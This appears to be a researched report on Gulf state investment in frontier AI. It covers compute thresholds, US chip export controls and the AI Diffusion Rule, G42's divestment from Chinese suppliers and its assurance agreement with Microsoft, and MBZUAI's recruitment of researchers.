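# Gulf state investment in AI and the location of frontier development

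## What a frontier model requires and what the Gulf states have bought

Since the late 2010s, the governments of Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have invested state money in artificial intelligence. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), started earliest and has done the most. Between them, the three governments have founded a university and several research institutes, hired researchers from abroad, built data centres, ordered advanced American chips and bought shares in American AI companies. Some of this spending is relevant to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. American companies have trained most of those models, largely in the United States. The Gulf purchases raise the question of whether the ability to build frontier models is moving to the Gulf, and whether safety commitments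 and legal controls are moving with it.

### The inputs to a frontier model

A developer needs chips, electricity, researchers, data and money. Chips supply compute, the processing capacity used to train and run a model. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and governments use the same unit in their rules. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that an American rule of January 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶.

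Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s working for ninety days. With their servers and cooling, those chips draw roughly 45 megawatts. The campus that the UAE and the United States announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025 has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than a hundred times as much. Most of the demand for a site that size comes from larger runs, experiments and running finished models for customers.

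Training a model and running it use chips differently. In training, the developer passes enormous amounts of text, code and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, a little at each step. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so they usually sit at one site or a few closely linked sites. Training ends with a file of weights, and running the model means using those weights to answer requests. A single request occupies only a few chips, so a company can spread the work over many sites near its users, and the load grows as customers are added. The same chips can do both jobs. The boundary has also blurred because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly while a grader scores the results. Much of the compute in that stage goes to running the model.

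Compute is plentiful outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to *AI scaling*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also by Epoch AI, estimates that the total is probably still under half with the laboratories inside Google and Meta included. A Gulf fund with enough money and the right permissions can buy a large share of this one input without outbidding OpenAI. It has to keep buying, though, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

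A frontier developer needs more than chips. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier. The company attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms, and since June it has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to algorithms, which it says come from skilled labour and compute for experiments.

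A laboratory that knows the best methods needs fewer chips than outsiders had assumed, so even a modest cluster in Abu Dhabi could be very useful. But most of the best methods are trade secrets of a few American companies. A buyer cannot purchase them directly, though it can hire people who know some of them. Hiring may be becoming less effective, because AI systems now do part of the research and a laboratory without access to the strongest models lacks that help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much of the company's research and development AI performs.

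The Gulf states began with money and cheap energy, but they have had to get chips and researchers from abroad. The chips are subject to American law.

### The Gulf bodies

Nine organisations do most of the buying and building.

| Body | Role | Owner | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | AI and cloud company; lead builder of the Abu Dhabi campus | Private company; shareholders include Mubadala (an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund), the American investor Silver Lake and Microsoft | UAE |
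| Core42 | Cloud and computing services | G42 | UAE |
| Khazna | Builds and operates data centres | G42 (majority), with MGX and Silver Lake | UAE |
| MGX | Invests in AI companies and infrastructure | Mubadala and G42 as founding partners | UAE |
| Institute of Foundation Models | Trains models | Part of the state-funded Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | UAE |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Applied research; trains the Falcon models | Abu Dhabi government, through its Advanced Technology Research Council | UAE |
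| Humain | Data centres, models and AI services | Public Investment Fund (majority) | Saudi Arabia |
| Public Investment Fund | Sovereign fund | Saudi state | Saudi Arabia |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Sovereign fund | Qatari state | Qatar |

A sovereign fund is an investment fund that a state owns. G42 is harder to classify. It is a private company with foreign shareholders, but its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother, who also chairs MGX and the council that directs Abu Dhabi's AI policy. The difference between a state body and a company close to the state has legal consequences. When the United States eased restrictions on chip exports to UAE government agencies in July 2026, it excluded government-owned corporations.

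### Why location matters

Two states have power over a data centre that uses imported chips. The host state controls the land, the electricity supply, the police and the courts, so it can inspect the building, cut its electricity or order its operator to hand something over. The exporting state decides whether the data centre can get the chips and, later, their replacements. Chips become outdated quickly, so the exporting state keeps this power for as long as the operator wants to stay near the frontier.

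The best sites for data centres may lie outside Washington's reach. In *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Harithas argued that companies put data centres where power is cheap, building is easy and governments offer incentives. Such places may not share American priorities, and Harithas doubts that the United States can easily shield them from Beijing. Most American policy towards the Gulf has been shaped by the danger of diversion, in which controlled chips pass to a recipient the exporting country has not allowed, above all in China.

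### How American chip controls bind a foreign buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These apply to a buyer in Riyadh because they regulate the goods, wherever the buyer is. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015), the regulations cover goods made in the United States, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, and certain foreign goods that are the direct product of American technology or of plants that are themselves its direct product. Lawyers call the last provision the foreign direct product rule. Nvidia designs its chips in California and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, but TSMC's factories depend on American equipment and software. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan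 to Abu Dhabi therefore needs American permission. The United States used the same reasoning to extend its controls to memory chips from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains.

An American-made item stays under the regulations no matter how many times it is resold, and an owner may need permission to ship it to another country or even to transfer it to another company in the same country. BIS can fine violators and bar them from receiving American exports. It cannot enter a foreign data centre without permission, though it does keep an export control officer in the UAE. Its strongest leverage over a Gulf buyer is probably its power to block future shipments.

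US export controls on chips depend on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The controls apply from a TPP of 4,800, or from 1,600 if the chip's performance per unit area is high enough, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, more than three times the main threshold.

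An exporter needs a licence from BIS to send a controlled chip to a given recipient. Whether BIS grants one depends largely on the review policy it has announced. A "presumption of denial" amounts to a ban, as CSIS notes, while under a presumption of approval BIS can still ask questions and attach conditions. A licence exception lets the exporter ship without applying if the transaction meets every condition of the exception.

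Much of the rest depends on country groups, which are lists in the regulations. A country can be in several. Group A:5 contains close partners, which qualify for the broadest exceptions. Group D contains countries that raise concerns: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The Gulf monarchies were in D:4, so when BIS extended its chip controls beyond China, it covered them through a list that officials had drawn up because of concerns about missile technology.

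That extension took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required licences for advanced chips going to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country also belonged to A:5 or A:6. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman among the affected states. The reason was a heightened risk of diversion to China, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. BIS said it would presume approval for buyers outside the embargoed group and Macau, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters there. On paper, then, a Gulf buyer needed a licence but could expect to get one.

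### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case licensing with a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule, released on 13 January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its purpose as keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Under the terms listed in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), eighteen allies, none of them in the Gulf, could buy advanced chips without limit. Other countries outside the embargoed group could each import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their governments signed an agreement with Washington. A company from one of those countries that met security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 more over two years. Trusted American and allied companies could place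 up to 7% of their worldwide AI capacity in any one country, which the White House said would keep "frontier training at home".

By the same arithmetic, 50,000 H100s in one cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The cap would not have kept a determined Gulf state from training one model of that size, but it would have limited the number of such runs and the experiments and services that use most of a frontier laboratory's compute.

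Two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and demoted dozens of friendly countries to "second-tier status". That complaint carried weight in the Gulf, where governments saw themselves as partners, but it did not address the concern behind the rule, that a host state's interests could diverge from Washington's after the chips arrived.

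The announcement was a press release, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the order not to enforce the rule was also a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advised exporters that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. In July the administration told Congress that it no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), and in November BIS formally removed most of the text. None of this freed Gulf buyers from the 2023 licence requirement for countries in group D:4. BIS confirmed that it was still enforcing that requirement in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Federal Register notice that moved the UAE out of the group.

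### Owning, hosting, using and controlling weights

News reports tend to describe any large data centre in the Gulf as Gulf AI capacity. The phrase can cover four quite different positions.

The owner of the chips decides who can use them and keeps them when a customer leaves. A host provides the land, building and power. It earns rent and has physical access to the chips, but it cannot train anything on machines that someone else owns and operates. A user rents processing time, often over a network from another country, which export lawyers call remote access. A user can train a frontier model without owning a chip, as OpenAI did when it trained its best-known models on Microsoft's machines. Whoever has the weights at the end can run and alter the model on any suitable chips, wherever they are.

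According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the Abu Dhabi campus, American companies will help operate it, and its compute is for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. If an American developer trains a frontier model there and keeps the weights, Abu Dhabi will have hosted the training without gaining the model. A Gulf company could train its own model there if it became one of the approved providers and used its share of the compute to do so.

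The Diffusion Rule had separate controls for the use of chips and for model weights. Its text, in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), required chip buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not rent the chips to companies from elsewhere to train the most powerful models without permission from BIS. It restricted exports of the weights of such models unless the developer had published them. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights, so a closed model above the rule's threshold that a UAE company trained in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips would have come under American law, as would any later version made by further training.

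Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS dropped its control on model weights and, in the same rule, required licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies substantial remote access. American law therefore controls the chips and, in part, their users, but it no longer has a control aimed at the models a Gulf laboratory trains on chips it lawfully holds.

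The size of a Gulf purchase is a poor guide to its effect. Assessing a deal requires knowing who owns the chips, who may use them and who keeps the model weights, since these determine who can now build what. It also requires knowing whether that ability came with a commitment, such as a licence condition, a clause in an agreement between governments or a developer's published safety policy, and who can enforce it. BIS can withhold chips and a host government can shut a site, but a company that has made a promise only to itself can change its mind.

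## G42's break with Chinese suppliers and its agreement with Microsoft

Before G42 could buy advanced American chips in quantity, it had to convince the US government that the chips would not end up serving China. In 2023 its data centres still ran partly on equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company on the American trade blacklist, and its investment fund held shares in Chinese technology companies. By the spring of 2024 G42 had promised to give up both. Microsoft had also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, on terms that officials in Washington and Abu Dhabi helped to shape.

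### Who controls G42

G42 was founded in 2018. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). Bloomberg (2024) identifies G42's parent as Royal Group, the sheikh's private investment firm. Royal Group also owns most of International Holding Co. (IHC), the UAE's largest listed conglomerate. IHC once reported in a filing that it had acquired control of G42, then told Bloomberg that the deal had not gone through.

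The sheikh's public and private roles overlap. He chairs ADQ, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and when G42 set up a $10 billion technology fund in 2022, its partner was a company that ADQ owned directly or through a subsidiary, according to PE Insights. A sale between these companies can change the legal owner while leaving the same man in charge.

### Chinese suppliers and Chinese holdings

Some of G42's Chinese ties are well documented. According to *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023), G42 bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, owned about $100 million of shares in TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and had dealings with the genomics company BGI. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, spoke openly about the Huawei purchases when he announced that they would end.

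In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American officials feared G42 could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. According to The Decoder, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon during a visit. Officials also worried about the genetic data of Americans who had taken COVID tests that G42 helped to supply. Xiao replied that G42 had always handled data carefully and that no sensitive information had leaked from its American link.

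Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, took the accusations further in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 3 January 2024 (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). He asked whether G42 and thirteen subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. BIS requires licences for exports to parties on that list and often refuses them. Gallagher alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military and intelligence services. He also connected Xiao to DarkMatter, an Emirati spyware maker with several Chinese subsidiaries, and warned that Huawei might reach advanced computing through G42. For the central claim about Xiao, he cited documents that the committee had reviewed but readers of the letter could not check.

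G42 denied any connection to China's government or military industry and said that having partners worldwide was standard practice for a technology company, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). It also said that since 2022 its strategy had been to align with American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies (The National, 2024). That claim is hard to reconcile with Xiao's account a month earlier, when he presented the phasing out of Huawei hardware as a new policy. G42 also still held the ByteDance shares at the time.

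In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation, that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and then helped extend the range of China's PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called the accusation "false and defamatory" (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). The public evidence comes from unnamed people describing classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot confirm or refute the allegation.

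In private negotiations in 2023, G42 reached an understanding with BIS that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). That December, Xiao announced the break with Chinese hardware suppliers. In February 2024, G42's investment arm, 42XFund, told the Financial Times that it had left all its Chinese investments but gave no details of the sales, according to DailyAI's *Abu Dhabi-based AI firm G42 cuts ties with Chinese firms* (2024). Gallagher welcomed the news. His committee later described G42's announcement as following its own inquiry, but Xiao had made the choice public a month before Gallagher wrote his letter. BIS could have cut off G42's chips, so its threat probably influenced the company more.

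In July 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Lunate, an investment firm within IHC, had taken over the management of 42XFund, which had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Neither G42 nor Lunate commented on the substance. If the report was right, the Chinese assets had left G42 but stayed within Sheikh Tahnoon's group. Bloomberg could not establish exactly what G42 had promised Washington about them, so the transfer may have met the terms of the deal while defeating its purpose.

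G42's removal of Chinese hardware is harder to trace. Asia Financial, citing Reuters, described it as a "lengthy task" that G42 had begun by February 2024. Microsoft said in September 2024 that G42's older public cloud systems were still moving to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, as planned. Neither company appears to have published an independent inspection of any Chinese equipment that remains.

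### The terms of the assurance agreement

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 would move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, and the two companies would sell cloud and AI services together in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. The New York Times described the deal as "largely orchestrated" by the Biden administration, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *Microsoft makes high-stakes AI play in tech Cold War* (2024). The deal also reportedly required G42 to remove Chinese equipment (The Washington Times, 2024).

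The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" between Microsoft and G42, rather than between their governments. Under it, each company gives security assurances to its own government. *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters article carried by Free Malaysia Today, reported in May 2024 that the two governments had no direct agreement on the transfer of sensitive technology.

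The companies announced the agreement without publishing its text. Some terms appear in the original announcement, Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), and Microsoft's November 2025 account of its UAE spending. Others are public only because Microsoft executives described them to Reuters.

| Subject | The companies' written statements | Executives' descriptions to Reuters, May 2024 |
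|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Both companies will meet or exceed American standards for physical security and cybersecurity | Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate and restricted area for chips and weights |
| Customer screening | Both will follow best practice in checking customers' identities; G42's own policy bars business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List | G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it |
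| Model weights | General standards for export controls and technology transfer, with no published rule for weights | Microsoft might export weights in a second phase, with approval from the Commerce Department; it had not settled how to protect them |
| Responsible AI | G42 is adopting Microsoft's policies on the design and use of applications, safety and security plans for training and deployment, and red teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) | No further detail |
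| Compliance | A joint committee meets every quarter and staff review progress every week | Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London |

G42's policy of screening against the Consolidated Screening List leaves it free to deal with Chinese companies that the US government has not listed. The ban on Chinese companies training models is broader, but it covers only Microsoft's technology. Neither published term would clearly stop a Chinese customer from renting chips that G42 had bought elsewhere, so US export rules would have to prevent that.

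Smith told Reuters that developers could not encrypt a model's weights while the model was running, and that a promising way to do so was at least a year off. Anyone with enough access to the machines might therefore copy the weights, so Microsoft was considering a locked area within the data centre. At the time, no American regulation restricted the export of AI models. The Diffusion Rule later added a control on weights, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it within months and BIS has since dropped it. For much of its life, the private agreement has probably protected weights more than any public rule has.

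The responsible-AI terms are vaguer. They include plans for training, so in principle they apply to the models G42 builds as well as those it resells. But the published descriptions don't specify any dangerous capabilities G42 must test for or any results that would require it to stop. G42 later addressed these matters in its own safety framework. The two companies also announced a centre for responsible AI in September 2024, and in February 2025 they founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The foundation funds research and promotes standards, but Microsoft's account of it mentions no power to inspect or sanction anyone, including its founders.

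### The chips Microsoft was licensed to ship

Microsoft reports its chip shipments in A100-equivalents, the A100 being an older Nvidia chip with a little under a third of the computing speed of an H100. Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more, as Nvidia's newer GB300s. Microsoft attributes the approvals largely to its work on the cybersecurity and national-security conditions in the licences.

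Together these come to about 26,000 H100-equivalents. A single training run using every chip at 40% of peak speed would take nearly four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Microsoft instead uses the chips, in data centres around the country, to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, as well as open-source models. Smith told Semafor (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*, 2025) that Microsoft had been about to run out of capacity in the UAE when the September licences came through.

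Microsoft has to load a model's weights onto its chips to run it, so the weights of some leading American models have presumably already been in the UAE, in data centres that Microsoft controls. Emirati customers can use those models but cannot freely alter them or move them elsewhere. G42 gained a cloud business and a close view of how Microsoft operates, but not the models or the chips.

G42 did not yet have its own licence when Smith spoke to Semafor. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of 35,000 GB300s directly to G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. This allowed G42 to own a large stock of advanced chips, which Microsoft's licences had not.

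### Who can inspect, and who can punish

Microsoft has the best view of what G42 does with American technology. Its staff speak to G42's every week, and Smith sits on G42's board. Microsoft is also G42's shareholder, supplier and partner in selling to other countries, which gives it reasons to fix a problem quietly. But it could lose its own export licences in a scandal over diversion, so it also has reasons to look for problems. Microsoft says both governments oversee the companies' work under the agreement, but it has not publicly mentioned any right for American officials to enter a G42 site.

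If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek penalties through arbitration in London without going through the UAE's courts, and it could seize G42's assets in many countries. But arbitration is usually private, so the public might never hear of a breach. The American government is not a party to the contract. It can refuse or revoke licences and put G42 on the Entity List, but it had those powers before the agreement. Smith described the provisions for Commerce's approval as "informal" and said that Raimondo made it clear whether she approved, so the arrangement depends heavily on who is commerce secretary.

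Senate Banking Democrats argue that the current administration has a conflict of interest. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment vehicle linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined its board. The Democrats' report is partisan, relies mostly on press coverage and does not prove that the investment influenced any decision. But punishing G42 would now mean acting against a business partner of the president's family.

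If Microsoft left, it could withdraw its cloud services and the models it hosts. It would still own its chips but would have to follow American export rules to sell or move them. Public sources do not show which of G42's duties would continue after the partnership ended. The responsible-AI policies would be the easiest to drop, because no export rule clearly requires them.

Microsoft seems unlikely to leave abruptly. The war with Iran cast doubt on the region's AI plans, yet Microsoft intends to spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, according to Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*. But G42 is becoming less dependent on Microsoft. In July 2026 the Commerce Department exempted G42 from chip licences, on condition that it become an American company within nine months. At the time, the head of BIS was calling the agency's enforcement understaffed, according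 to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). The exemption lets G42 buy its own chips, so it has less to lose if Microsoft cuts it off, and BIS has fewer licence applications in which to ask questions.

### The case for the deal and the case against it

The Biden administration defended the deal mainly as a way to draw the UAE away from China. Lim reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a positive development because it had pushed out Huawei. Raimondo wanted to draw the UAE out of China's "camp", according to The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024). Without an American offer, G42 could have gone on buying from Chinese suppliers, and Washington would have had little say over how it used their equipment. The deal also imposed some obligations before the law did. In May 2024, G42 had already agreed to check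 its customers, while American regulators had only proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to do so.

Critics in Congress objected to the secrecy and the pace. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the executive had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. Microsoft says that it consulted members of both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response. This may also be true, since McCaul's complaint was about the government. In a July letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024), McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before any technology was transferred. They also wanted much stronger safeguards for the second phase and pointed out that the UAE's president had recently discussed AI cooperation in Beijing. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon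 officials also doubted that G42 would ever separate completely from China.

The later reports about Lunate and the missile technology strengthened the critics' case. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, responded to the missile report with *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), which urged the United States to slow AI exports to the Gulf. The events in the missile report date from 2022, before the agreement, so they are better evidence about G42's trustworthiness than about whether the agreement works. The transfer to Lunate is more damaging because it came after G42's promise and may have left the same person in control of the Chinese assets.

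On the public evidence, the bargain changed where G42 buys its technology, but it is a much weaker way of exporting safety norms. Its most specific terms concern who may use American technology, and a credible threat backed them. Its terms on how G42 should develop its own models are general, and only Microsoft has a known means of enforcing them.

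## A state-funded AI university in Abu Dhabi and the recruitment of researchers

Microsoft's agreement with G42 covered equipment and customers, but training a model also takes researchers. Abu Dhabi had few of its own when it announced Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in October 2019. Asharq Al-Awsat's *'University of Artificial Intelligence' Established in Abu Dhabi* presented it as a place where graduate students, businesses and governments could advance the field. The interim president, the Oxford professor Sir Michael Brady, was more open about the economic purpose in Times Higher Education's *AI university president hopeful that Middle East can ‘catch up’*. He wanted to attract some of the world's brightest students, who he hoped would then work in the UAE and help it move beyond oil.

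### Control, money and size

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI council, and as the council's chairman he appoints the university's board. In February 2025 he reconstituted it under Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who also heads the sovereign fund Mubadala. MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025) lists eight other members, including three Abu Dhabi officials, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman. Daniela Rus, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Lisa Su, who runs the American chip company AMD, come from outside the emirate. The university's president, Eric Xing, a machine-learning researcher who is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is the eighth.

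Al Mubarak, Xiao and another trustee, Jassem Al Zaabi, also sit on the AI council, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues a resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. MBZUAI's *Our university* describes the university as a strategic think tank with a vital role in advancing the government's priorities.

The government pays for most students. *روضة المريخي* (إبراهيم, 2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, quotes an associate vice-president of the university as saying that Abu Dhabi supports full scholarships for everyone except students on the applied master's programme. Students can also get between 20,000 and 200,000 dirhams (about $5,400 to $54,000) for a project. The total cost to the state is harder to establish. In its 2022–23 fact book, MBZUAI reported 30 million dirhams (about $8 million) in signed external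 funding agreements. That probably covered only a small part of the cost of a university with 258 students, few or none of whom paid fees.

Xing recalls in *President's message* that the university started with seven faculty members and 78 students. He also sets long-term targets there of 400 faculty, 1,500 researchers and more than 3,000 students. By November 2026 the university had about 906 students, of whom some 250 were undergraduates and a fifth were Emirati. It says it has 140 faculty members.

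The headline figure of 140 faculty seems to include people who live in Heidelberg, Paris or Toronto. According to MBZUAI (2026), 24 people joined between January and August, but only 13 of them hold resident posts. The other 11 are affiliated, adjunct or visiting professors, most of whom keep a job elsewhere. Xing's page gives an earlier total of 116, and adding all 24 newcomers brings it to 140.

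Outsiders can check the university's research output more easily than its claims about budgets, pay and what its graduates go on to do. The university ranks tenth in the world across six AI-related fields on CSRankings, a public website that counts papers at leading computer-science conferences. That is remarkable for such a young institution, but the ranking measures publishing, which takes far less money and engineering than training a frontier model.

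### What Abu Dhabi offers researchers

Professors at the university get generous salaries, pay no income tax and do not need to seek research grants, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. Elizabeth Churchill, who left Google to start the department of human-computer interaction, called the pay packages "more favourable" than those at top-tier universities. The risk is that the arrangement will end if the state loses interest in it.

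Trouble in American science helps the university recruit students. Alexander Pretko, an American doctoral student and former banker who first came on an exchange visit, told Rest of World that funding at home was "tenuous" and opportunities scarce, according to *The UAE's University of AI is a pipeline for top tech talent* (2025). In 2025 about 2,000 people applied for 57 places on a month-long internship that the university uses for recruitment, and a quarter of the interns (about 14) came from American campuses, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi AI university draws US students* (2025). Gulf News' *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence welcomes largest cohort* reported that the university received more than 8,000 applications for its degree programmes that autumn and accepted 5%.

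Most of the foreign students come from countries such as China, India, Kazakhstan and Egypt, whose citizens have found it increasingly hard to study in the United States or Britain. The UAE offers graduates help with a "golden visa", a long-term residence permit that doesn't depend on an employer. In exchange, according to Semafor, the UAE government owns any intellectual property that comes out of the campus, which is more than an American funder would usually keep.

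### A laboratory in three countries

MBZUAI launched its Institute of Foundation Models on 22 May 2025. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The institute trains the K2 models and Jais, an Arabic model. It says it is headquartered in Abu Dhabi and has research hubs in Silicon Valley and Paris.

The launch, however, took place in Mountain View, California, a few miles from the institute's new laboratory in Sunnyvale. Xing said then that the move, which took the university to where the researchers were, gave it access to "a talent pool that understands how to scale research into real-world applications", according to MBZUAI (2025).

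The university's purpose is to bring talent to the UAE, but in 2026 its Institute of Foundation Models was recruiting many of its best-paid model builders in California. Jobera's *Ifm Us*, a copy of the institute's vacancies from June 2026 on a recruitment site, showed 20 of its 47 open posts. Fourteen of the 20, including most of the research scientist posts, had salaries in dollars, at up to $450,000 a year. Two speech researchers would work in Paris, and the only two posts marked as being in Abu Dhabi were for project managers. The list probably understates hiring in the Gulf, since it seems to come from the American branch's recruitment page. The institute's *Research Scientist* (2026), for example, advertised a post in Abu Dhabi working on simulated environments.

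The Institute of Foundation Models' *Research Scientist*, an advert for a computer-vision scientist in Sunnyvale, offers $200,000 to $500,000 a year, an American pension plan and sponsorship for an American visa. The salary is good, although the leading laboratories have paid their most sought-after researchers many times as much. MBZUAI's *HPC Engineer* advertises a high-performance computing job in Sunnyvale, monitoring the institute's systems and helping its researchers while it is night in Abu Dhabi. The institute evidently runs its clusters as one operation across eleven or twelve time zones, and a researcher in California may well be training a model on chips in the Gulf.

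The university as a whole has largely drawn talent to the Gulf. For the people who train its largest models, however, the job adverts suggest that Gulf money has more often gone to where they already work.

Where the institute's engineers live matters because much of the skill of training large models is in people's heads. If the best of them live in Sunnyvale, Abu Dhabi can decide what they build and own the result, but it can't count on keeping them. California voids most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, which makes it easier for the institute, OpenAI and Google to hire from one another. If Abu Dhabi closed the Sunnyvale office, most of the staff could find work nearby, and Abu Dhabi would be left with its chips, its code and whichever researchers had settled in the emirate.

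The office also brings part of the institute's work under American law. Export rules cover releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as well as shipping it abroad. They do not cover information that its owner publishes, and the institute publishes most of what it makes. The rules would restrict the institute more if it began to keep its methods secret.

### Who comes and who stays

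Thirteen resident professors joined the university in 2026. Six came from the United States, three from Europe, and two from Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and one had earlier worked in Moscow. The thirteenth, Numan Saeed, was the university's first PhD graduate. Most of the 13 are early in their careers, and four are computational biologists. Only one specialises in language models, and none came straight from a company that trains frontier models. The best-known recruit, Anil Jain, an authority on fingerprint and face recognition, has an adjunct post and remains a professor at Michigan State University.

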